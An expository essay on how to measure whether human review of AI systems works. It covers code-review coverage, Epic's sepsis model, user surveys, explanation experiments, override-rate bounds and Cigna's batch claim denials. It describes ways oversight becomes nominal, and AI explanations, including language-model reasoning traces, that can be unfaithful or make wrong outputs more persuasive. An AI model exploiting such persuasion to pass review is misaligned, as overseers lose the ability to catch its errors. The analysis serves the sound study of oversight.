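The merge rate measures how much gets past reviewers, so it is almost no evidence of how well they review. A team that approved everything would have a very high merge rate. As He and colleagues say, once review becomes lenient or automated, the standard for merging has itself changed.

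Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge. If lax review had let through many more conspicuous faults, developers would have reverted more changes. He and colleagues also checked whether developers who had just merged an AI-written change were more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, and found no significant difference. They interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is fair. But bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

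The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about the reviewers, because it has several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer caught. The code may have become cleaner as the models improved. More faults may have got through unnoticed so far, since the revert rate misses slow damage such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Or human review may never have caught many faults, so losing some of it made little difference. In that case, the 89% coverage in early 2025 did not indicate effective oversight either.

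The coverage figures are more informative, because they set a ceiling. If faults are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes, then

share of faults that people catch = share of changes they review × their catch rate on those changes.

With human review of 68% of changes, even perfect reviewers would catch only 68% of the faults. If reviewers catch half of the faults in the changes they review (an invented figure), the fall in coverage from 89% to 68% cut the share of all faults caught from about 45% to 34%. A company can raise this limit by sending its riskiest changes to human reviewers, but it then has to show that it can identify those changes.

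Usage data are most useful for detecting failures of oversight. People can't oversee an AI system with a review tool they don't open, so low use of the review step is close to proof that oversight is failing. The measure should be use of the review step, not use of the AI, since the two moved in opposite directions at the company studied. Usage data can also give an early warning. When review became a burden, the company increasingly bypassed it, and late in the study it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. A rising load per reviewer is a reason to expect the same elsewhere.

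### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of wide adoption without independent evidence is a sepsis model used in American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. The clinician who receives the alert is the reviewer, and has to dismiss false alerts and notice patients with sepsis whom the model misses.

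Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model. It came with Epic's record system, which 56% of U.S. hospitals and health systems used, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A hospital could therefore have the model because it used the record system, even if no one had tested the model on that hospital's patients.

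*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores of Epic's model against 38,455 hospital stays. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model missed two-thirds of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and it flagged only 183 (7% of the 2,552) who had not received timely antibiotics.

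Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In Epic's favor, the 183 patients are the ones for whom an alert could make a difference, and a hospital may accept many false alarms to find them. Part of the disagreement was about when sepsis begins. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Later that year, a study from MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University found that the warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, according to Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*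 gives AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Another study, of 77,000 adults in hospital, suggests why clinicians might have trusted the model too much. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) explains that the model appeared accurate when it made predictions after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. By then, their clinicians already suspected sepsis. The first version used antibiotics as one of its predictors. A doctor who orders antibiotics and then sees a high score may take the score as confirmation, when it partly reflects her own order.

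Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can adapt the new version to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Hospitals had again adopted the model before there was enough evidence, as nobody had yet published an external validation of the new version across several centres.

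*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provided that validation in February 2026, using 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. The model's alerts still need a good reviewer. At a threshold that finds 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients have sepsis. Clinicians therefore have to dismiss about three to seven false alerts for every true one, and four in ten patients with sepsis are not flagged in time.

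Hundreds of hospitals adopted each of the two versions, although one did poorly in several external tests and the other did much better. A hospital therefore could not have used adoption rates to tell which kind of model it had. Adoption was even weaker evidence of whether clinicians were catching the errors.

### Satisfied users and the errors they miss

A survey seems to offer better support for satisfaction as a measure of oversight. Pyae asked 153 chatbot users, mostly students and two-thirds of them daily users, to rate statements about their habits. He combined the ratings of four statements into an oversight score, which had a correlation of .51 with satisfaction (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). An organisation might conclude that satisfied users are good overseers.

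The individual habits suggest a different interpretation:

| Statement about | Correlation with satisfaction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve an answer | .48 | .36 |
| Preferring to approve its actions before it does anything automatically | .39 | .33 |
| Feeling comfortable telling it that it is wrong | .38 | .35 |
| Double-checking information before acting on it | .21 | .10 (not significant) |

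Asking for a shorter answer is a way to get a better one, which would explain why people who do it are happier with the result, but it has little to do with finding errors. Double-checking is the only habit that resembles the reviewer's task. Its correlation with satisfaction is .21, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in satisfaction. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme answers because it uses only their order, is indistinguishable from zero.

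Even a correlation of .9 would not have shown whether users catch errors, because both numbers come from users' descriptions of themselves and no one compared a chatbot's answers with the ground truth. People who tend to agree with statements will agree with both kinds, and Pyae acknowledges that this may inflate the results. A user can also honestly report that she double-checks everything and still catch few errors, for example if she checks by asking the same chatbot to explain its reasoning.

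Users can be satisfied with an AI system without feeling in control of it. In Pyae's data, more than three-quarters of users were satisfied, but only 45% felt in control of the chatbot. A hospital that found the same split among its radiologists should ask whether they have enough causal power over the tool to correct it.

Buçinca and colleagues compared people's opinions with their performance. Online participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was wrong a quarter of the time. It justified its answers in half of the session by listing the ingredients it had recognised, and in the other half by showing four photographs of similar meals. The explanations sometimes revealed the mistakes, as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

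The 65 participants who saw both kinds of explanation liked the ingredient lists better and caught fewer errors with them.

| | Ingredient lists | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who trusted this AI more | 65% | 35% |
| Participants who preferred this AI | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Since each question had two possible answers, the last row is the catch rate. With the version they preferred, participants caught the AI's errors no more often than random guessing would have (50%). The reliance slope, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 29 percentage points with the ingredient lists and 41 with the photographs. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant, so the preferred version did not clearly make up for its disadvantage elsewhere.

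The experiment also casts doubt on asking reviewers how the AI works, a common substitute for testing them. In a separate test, 183 participants had to predict the AI's decision from its explanation. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation, and this time most of them preferred the photographs. Anyone using this test to choose between the two designs would have seen no difference in performance and reached the opposite conclusion about which one users prefer. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore it. Similarly, a hospital that quizzes its radiologists on how a tool reaches its results can learn whether they are able to follow the tool's reasoning when they have to, but not whether they do so at the end of a shift.

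This comparison covers one pair of designs, on a task with nothing at stake, and average trust differed by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It shows that people can prefer the version that makes them worse reviewers, not that they generally do. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments with almost identical set-ups. Their findings also fit earlier work they cite. Green and Chen found that people who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse, and Lai and Tan found that people could not accurately estimate their own performance.

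Low satisfaction is often more informative than high satisfaction, because complaints tend to be specific. Saleem and colleagues describe a study across 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians reported more difficulty interpreting the AI's output. A reviewer who doesn't understand the output is less likely to notice when it's wrong, and a hospital can act on such complaints without waiting to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

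### Trust, and the effect of announcing a reviewer

Trust is harder to interpret than satisfaction because more of it is not always better. Reviewers need to trust correct outputs and doubt incorrect ones, and a single rating of their trust in the tool can't show whether they do. Trust is also easy to manipulate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they revealed the bias.

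Pyae's survey provides little evidence that people who distrust a chatbot check its answers more. The correlation between trusting the chatbot and double-checking its answers was .01. When he removed five people who had given the same response to every item, it became −.12, which was still not significant. A weak relationship may exist, and a single question about each is a crude measure. But a manager can't infer that staff are checking an AI system's outputs from a survey in which they say they distrust it.

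The mere presence of a human reviewer also influences trust in a system, both among the people it affects and among those deciding whether to use it. Johann Laux, co-author of the distinction between constitutive and corrective oversight, said on a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that empirical studies find people tend to trust an AI system more when told there is a human in the loop. He said that trust is a good predictor of adoption, but that it is misplaced if the human is not effective. He was summarizing other people's research and gave no figures, so the size of the effect and the conditions under which it holds remain unclear.

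If Laux is right, nominal oversight can raise adoption, because people respond to the announcement of oversight, which an organisation can make whether or not its reviewer catches anything. In that case, neither users' trust nor the resulting increase in use measures the reviewer's performance.

More use also means more exposure to the system's errors. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 applications a month and gets 5% of them, or 50, wrong. The organisation announces that it has appointed a reviewer, and applications rise to 1,500. The system now makes 75 errors. If the reviewer catches 20% of them and adds none of her own, 60 wrong decisions remain, 10 more than before she started. In general, if her catch rate is *c*, the number of wrong decisions rises whenever use grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *c*). At a catch rate of 20%, this happens when use grows by more than 25%.

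These figures are invented, and they leave out what the extra 500 applicants would have done otherwise. If those applicants would have gone to a human clerk who gets 10% of cases wrong, they are better off with the AI and its mediocre reviewer, which together get 4% wrong. But if the clerk gets only 2% wrong, the announcement has led them to choose a worse service. An honest announcement would give the error rate after review, as well as saying that a human reviewer is involved, so that applicants could judge which service is better.

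The announcement may also harm the reviewer. Laux mentioned Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame, even if the system's design gave her no real chance to prevent the harm.

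## The presence of explanations

One remedy for misplaced trust is to have the AI system explain its outputs, so that a reviewer can judge each output by the reasons for it. Reviewers often want such explanations. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer, in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Participants often went through every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted to see how the AI made its decisions and what it was good and bad at.

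The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues also lists explainability as a possible prerequisite for effective oversight. But a hospital can truthfully report that its AI tool explains every output without knowing whether those explanations have ever helped a radiologist catch a mistake.

### Five claims in one

"The system explains its outputs" can mean five different things.

| Claim | On a head scan | How to check it |
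|---|---|---|
| The system shows an explanation | A coloured overlay appears on the scan | Look at the screen |
| The explanation is faithful to how the model reached the output | The coloured region is what raised the haemorrhage score | Blank out the region and see whether the score falls |
| The reviewer reads it | The radiologist looks at the overlay before she signs | Watch her work |
| The reviewer understands it | She knows that the colour marks influence on the score, not blood | Ask her what the overlay means |
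| It helps her tell right outputs from wrong ones | She rejects more flags on calcium deposits, but no more flags on real bleeds | Compare her decisions with and without it |

Only the last claim is directly about oversight, and the other four can be true even when it is false. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, the two kinds of explanation were equally easy to follow, but one was better at exposing errors.

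Faithfulness gets a lot of attention because an unfaithful explanation seems deceptive. The problem is real in language models, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites work which found that many of their explanations do not consistently support their answers. But *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for a single decision, it matters more whether the reviewer can use the explanation to check the output. People often reach an answer by intuition and find the justification afterwards. A colleague can still check that justification, even though it misdescribes how they reached the answer. A list of every numerical weight in a large statistical model would be faithful but useless to a radiologist with a patient waiting. Faithfulness matters more to developers, who need to know what a model relies on to fix it, and it may help reviewers learn over time where the model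 fails.

Explanations come in several kinds. Highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the output, such as words in a CV or a region of a scan. A heat map is a form of highlighting in which the shading varies with the influence. Examples show similar cases. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "the system would have approved this loan if the applicant earned €200 more a month". Written reasons are sentences that justify the output.

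A confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that its output is right. It gives no reasons, but it is easy to show, so researchers often use it as a baseline for judging fuller explanations. Scores can be badly off unless developers correct them so that, for example, about 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are right. Even then, a reviewer can't use the score to tell which of those outputs are wrong.

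### How a reason can make a wrong output more persuasive

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that makes people defer to a more accurate AI improves their results, so Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI did about equally well.

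The study had 1,626 participants, who judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same with book reviews, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, an American law-school entrance exam. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw a recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument for the recommended answer. The researchers prepared these arguments themselves because they found no software that could generate reasonable ones.

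People working alone judged beer reviews correctly 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they reached 89%, higher than people or the AI achieved alone. Adding the highlights did not change accuracy significantly (88%), and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

The average was flat because two opposite effects offset each other. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people accept it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so both the false-alarm rate and the catch rate fell.

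Book reviews were an exception, where highlights improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could get these cases right without help, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. If so, explanations are most harmful when errors are hard to see, which is when reviewers most need help.

Fok and Weld use a film review to illustrate how an explanation can mislead. The review starts by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels it positive and highlights the praise. The praise is in the review and may have driven the AI's decision, so the explanation can be accurate and still make the wrong answer look well supported. An overseer who reads only the highlights will agree with the AI and think she has checked its answer.

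Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases but did not get significantly more answers right overall. To correct an error, they had to know the right answer as well as doubt the AI's.

### Explained advice in hiring

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations could protect people from wrong advice when selecting staff. Participants played a recruiter deciding whether each of 16 applicants met the criteria for a senior job at a car company. Half of the applicants did. An AI's advice was correct for three-quarters of the 16.

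Three of the five experiments, with 791 students in total, tested explanations. In two of these, a heat map shaded the words in each CV according to their importance to the AI. The third used a simpler display, with one bar for each criterion that was green if the AI judged that the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. The regression models that Cecil and colleagues report imply roughly these rates:

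| Experiment | Catch rate without explanation | Catch rate with explanation | False-alarm rate without | False-alarm rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map, 60 seconds per CV | 59% | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Heat map, no time limit | 67% | 60% | 23% | 20% |
| Bar charts | 64% | 65% | 22% | 20% |

Explanations had no significant effect on performance in any of the three experiments. Their estimated effect on the catch rate was positive in one heat-map experiment and negative in the other. The second experiment had only 95 participants who received advice, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

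Having people review the AI's advice also did not improve on the AI's accuracy. Participants with advice made the right decision 73 to 74% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by following the AI every time. When the advice was wrong, they were right about ten percentage points less often than people who had no advice.

The bar charts did make participants more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong. A company that judged oversight by its recruiters' confidence would have counted this as an improvement. The participants were students, but in an earlier experiment without explanations, human-resources staff were no better than students at rejecting wrong advice.

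### Written reasons from language models

Language models can now write the kind of argument that Bansal and colleagues had to prepare by hand, and they write fluent explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such explanations affect people who can't work out the answer themselves. High-school graduates saw eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

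Each participant saw one of five versions, with about 25 people per version. The first showed only the answer. The second added the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering, and the third added a summary of the trace. The fourth added an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, and the fifth added arguments both for and against the answer. The catch rates and false-alarm rates below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper.

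| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Reliance slope (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 8 |
| Reasoning trace | 45% | 24% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% | 13 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% | 17 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 21 |

The trace and the one-sided argument made people accept many more of the correct answers but did not help them catch the wrong ones. Only the two-sided argument brought the catch rate above the 50% expected from guessing. But each version produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the gap between catch rates of 42% and 53% could be due to chance.

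Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided argument improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because people who saw the reasoning trace were as accurate overall (60.4%) as those who saw the two-sided argument. Palod and colleagues also say that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but this share was highest (47%) among people who saw no explanation. A more defensible reading is that these explanations mainly led people to reject fewer correct answers, which is a benefit but doesn't make reviewers better at stopping errors.

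The experiment deliberately gave participants no way to check an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which participants did have the evidence documents. The explanations were highlights, written reasons or the model's step-by-step reasoning. None of them increased overreliance compared with no explanation, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Palod and colleagues cite a similar study by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. These studies used different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of having evidence to check against, but they all suggest that it matters.

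*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and finds that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often insufficient to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. It also finds that putting more effort into verification reduces complacency about wrong recommendations. An explanation that made verification easier might therefore help where others have not.

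### The case for explanations: cheaper checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong outputs because checking them takes more effort than it seems to be worth. On this view, most experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, adding up the fat in an AI's list of ingredients is hardly easier than judging the meal from its photograph. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking the output much easier than doing the task unaided.

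They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some versions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path did not affect overreliance in small mazes, which people could solve easily, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, as the theory predicted. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but were tedious to follow, and were no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

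In one version of the maze task, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions. But only 15 people saw this version, and the software that coloured the path had already found the error. If a hospital had software that recognised wrong readings that reliably, it would not need a radiologist to reject them. The other mazes were also easier to review than most real tasks, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues have shown that explanations can reduce overreliance when they let people find errors with little effort, but not how many explanations do so in practice.

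Fok and Weld think that few AI explanations let people verify the AI's answer. They compiled 29 tests of explanations from the literature and classified each by whether the explanation made this possible. In all five tests where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this gain, and in those three people did just as well with only recommendations and confidence scores. This closely fits their theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, but Fok and Weld classified the tests themselves after the results were out, so it isn't independent evidence for it. Their standard, doing better than either alone, is also higher than effective oversight requires.

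The maze path works because it is much easier to check than to find. Many problems in computer science are like this. But if the highlighted path crosses a wall, the reviewer knows only that this path fails, not whether another path leads to the same exit.

### A citation and a heat map

A citation that the reviewer can open is the everyday equivalent of the maze path. Suppose a case worker in a benefits office asks an AI assistant whether a claimant who has moved in with her sister still qualifies for housing support. The assistant answers yes and links to a paragraph of the regulations. The case worker opens it and finds that it covers only tenants who live alone. She has caught the error in half a minute, whereas searching the regulations herself would have taken ten minutes.

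Whether she opens the link depends on what she expects to gain. In simplified form, it is worth checking an answer if

chance that it is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × cost of the error > cost of checking.

Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong, checking reveals 90% of errors, and she would work for two hours to avoid a wrong decision. The left side is then 5.4 minutes, so it is worth spending half a minute to open the link, but not ten minutes searching. If the assistant also writes a paragraph of reasons that persuades her that only one answer in 500 is wrong, the left side falls to about 13 seconds, so she stops opening the link. The figures are invented, but they show how explanations can have opposite effects, since a link makes checking quicker and a persuasive argument can make it seem unnecessary.

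A case worker who opens the link can still miss errors. The source may contain an exception in a paragraph that the assistant didn't cite, or it may be unreliable itself.

A heat map on a head scan is much harder to check. The tool flags a bleed and colours a bright spot, which might be blood or a calcium deposit. The colour shows which area influenced the model's output, but it can look the same in either case. The radiologist still has to interpret the spot herself, so the map saves her only the time it takes to find it.

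A heat map occasionally exposes a mistake. Fok and Weld mention a lung-cancer model that highlights something outside the lung, which should worry any doctor. But they expect such clear signs to be rare, because an AI often makes a wrong decision for a plausible reason. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who rejects every output with a strange heat map will reject some correct ones. If the tool misses a bleed, the map has nothing to highlight, and the radiologist has to search the whole scan.

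### Doctors who benefited from marked X-rays

The best evidence that pointing to a region helps clinicians comes from chest X-rays. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. In half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the relevant area. With arrows, the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine rose by 5.66%. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because they had little room to improve.

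The arrows made these doctors less likely to reject a correct diagnosis, a mistake that may leave the patient untreated. This could matter a great deal at night or in rural hospitals, where these doctors often read X-rays without a radiologist.

The study provides no evidence about catching errors, however, because all the advice was correct. It counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice, so the accuracy it measured is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. The arrows may have helped doctors see the abnormality for themselves or just made the advice more convincing, and either would have produced the same result. The researchers expect their participants would often have followed wrong advice, as participants did in their previous study with the same cases.

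### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether an explanation supports oversight, an evaluator can give reviewers a mix of right and wrong outputs and randomly choose which ones include the explanation, keeping everything else the same, including any confidence score. The evaluator then compares the catch rate and the false-alarm rate with and without the explanation.

| Effect on catch rate | Effect on false-alarm rate | What the explanation does |
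|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls or stays the same | Helps reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones |
| Falls | Falls | Makes all outputs more persuasive |
| Rises | Rises | Makes reviewers more suspicious of all outputs |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Makes no difference to their decisions |

Signal detection theory has standard measures for distinguishing better judgement from a general shift towards accepting or rejecting recommendations. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe such a shift in an experiment that forced people to think harder, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer correct ones.

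The wrong outputs should come with the explanations the system produces when it errs. If the evaluator writes the explanations herself and makes their flaws too obvious, she will overestimate the catch rate.

An evaluator who measures catch rates should also record the final decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Thanks to perfect explanations, both always know when the AI is wrong, so their catch rates are 100%. But when they have to find the category themselves, Avery succeeds 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Avery therefore categorizes 82% of the images correctly and Blake 55%.

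For the experiment to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60% with reasonable reliability, the evaluator needs nearly 400 judgements of wrong outputs with the explanation and as many without it. If the tool errs on 5% of scans, collecting both sets from ordinary work would take more than 15,000 reviewed scans, so she will usually have to seed errors.

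## Approvals, overrides and time spent on review

An organisation that can't collect 15,000 reviewed scans may already have another kind of evidence, because reviewers' software usually logs what they do. The organisation can use the log to calculate the approval rate (the share of outputs that reviewers let through unchanged), the override rate (the share they reject or change) and the time they spend on each output.

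Approvals, overrides and review time seem to be closer measures of whether oversight works than satisfaction or trust. A radiologist has to override a tool to correct a wrong reading, but she can like the tool without ever correcting it. Logs also cover every case, including those reviewers have forgotten, and don't depend on how reviewers see themselves. But they rarely include the correct answer, so they usually don't show whether a reviewer was right to override an output.

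### Three reviewers

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B overrides 5% of the outputs at random, perhaps because she thinks a diligent reviewer should override something. Reviewer C overrides 80% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. The average results are as follows:

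| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs made wrong | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| C | 49.5 | 40 | 9.5 | 19.5 |

B and C both override about 5% of outputs, but B leaves almost five times as many errors as C, and more than A, who does nothing. The oversight effect (errors without review minus errors with it) is 0 for A, −45 for B and 30.5 for C.

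If a reviewer overrides every output that she identifies as wrong, then

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate.

C's override rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 4.95%. An auditor who knows only the override rate and the AI's error rate can't calculate what share of wrong outputs and what share of right outputs the reviewer overrides, because that leaves one equation with two unknowns. Fifty overrides of these 1,000 outputs could leave anywhere from no errors, if every overridden output was wrong, to 100 errors, if every one was right.

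Evaluators therefore need to split the override rate by whether the output was right. There are few overrides, so this takes less work than it seems. An auditor who finds the correct answer for each overridden case will see that about 40 of C's 50 overrides were justified, compared with two or three of B's. In signal detection theory, C has high sensitivity and B has none.

Checking overrides doesn't reveal the errors that reviewers approved, so the auditor also needs to check a random sample of approvals. Among 200 approved outputs, she would expect to find 10 errors for reviewer A or B and about two for reviewer C. Looking at only overrides or only approvals can mislead her. For example, a reviewer who overrides one output all year, and is right about it, has a perfect record on overrides however many errors they approved.

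### Very low override rates

Poland's employment offices once used a computer system to sort unemployed people into profiles, which determined what help they could get. Officials could change the result but rarely did. They may have reviewed cases in name only, or they may have examined every case carefully and found little to change because the system was nearly always right.

How much a low override rate proves depends on how often the AI is wrong. Each error that a reviewer corrects requires an override, so

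share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

Take an invented override rate of 0.5%.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Largest share of errors that reviewers can have corrected |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 2.5% |

In the last two rows, the override rate is enough to show that oversight is failing, even if every override was justified. In the first row, it is consistent with perfect review. Critics therefore need an estimate of the error rate to show that oversight is failing, and organisations need one to show that they have few overrides because the AI is good.

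Such an estimate is hard to get for job-seekers because there may be no agreed correct profile. Someone who finds work within a month may have needed no help or may have benefited from the help she got. An employment office could still have other officials interview a random sample of job-seekers and choose profiles without seeing the computer's result. If these officials disagreed with the computer in 20% of cases, while officials who saw its result changed it in 0.5%, those who saw it would probably be deferring to it. Some of the 20% would be ordinary differences of opinion, so the office would also need to know how often two officials disagree when neither has seen the result.

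Even then, the override rate wouldn't show why officials defer, for example whether they are short of time or have to justify every change in writing. These causes call for different remedies, and an organisation can investigate them by watching what officials must do to disagree.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If radiologists override 4% of an AI tool's readings in January and 1% in June, the tool may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking them. The bound above can help distinguish these explanations if the hospital rechecks a sample of readings from both months. If the tool's error rate was 4% in both months, radiologists corrected at most a quarter of its errors in June.

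### Cigna's batches of denials

Time stamps can show that a review was only nominal, even when nobody knows the AI's error rate. The best-known example comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor is meant to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy and use her own judgement.

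In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal company records and interviews with former staff to describe how Cigna handled some medical claims. Cigna had a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses, called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". When a claim didn't match the list, a computer marked it for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

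At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Giving each claim five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. Even if some reviews were longer than average, at most 1 claim in 250 could have received five minutes. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the cases.

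Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment of routine claims and never prevented care, because the reviews took place after treatment. In court, Cigna (2025) has also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx appears to be much simpler than most of what people now call AI, since it compares a claim with a list. But the doctor is still supposed to stop a wrong denial before it takes effect, as she would be with a more sophisticated system.

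If the records are accurate, the times show that doctors did not review most claims individually, but not that the denials were wrong. Muney said that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. A well-made list might be right most of the time, but the doctors could not have known when it was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, in a denial signed by a doctor who denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

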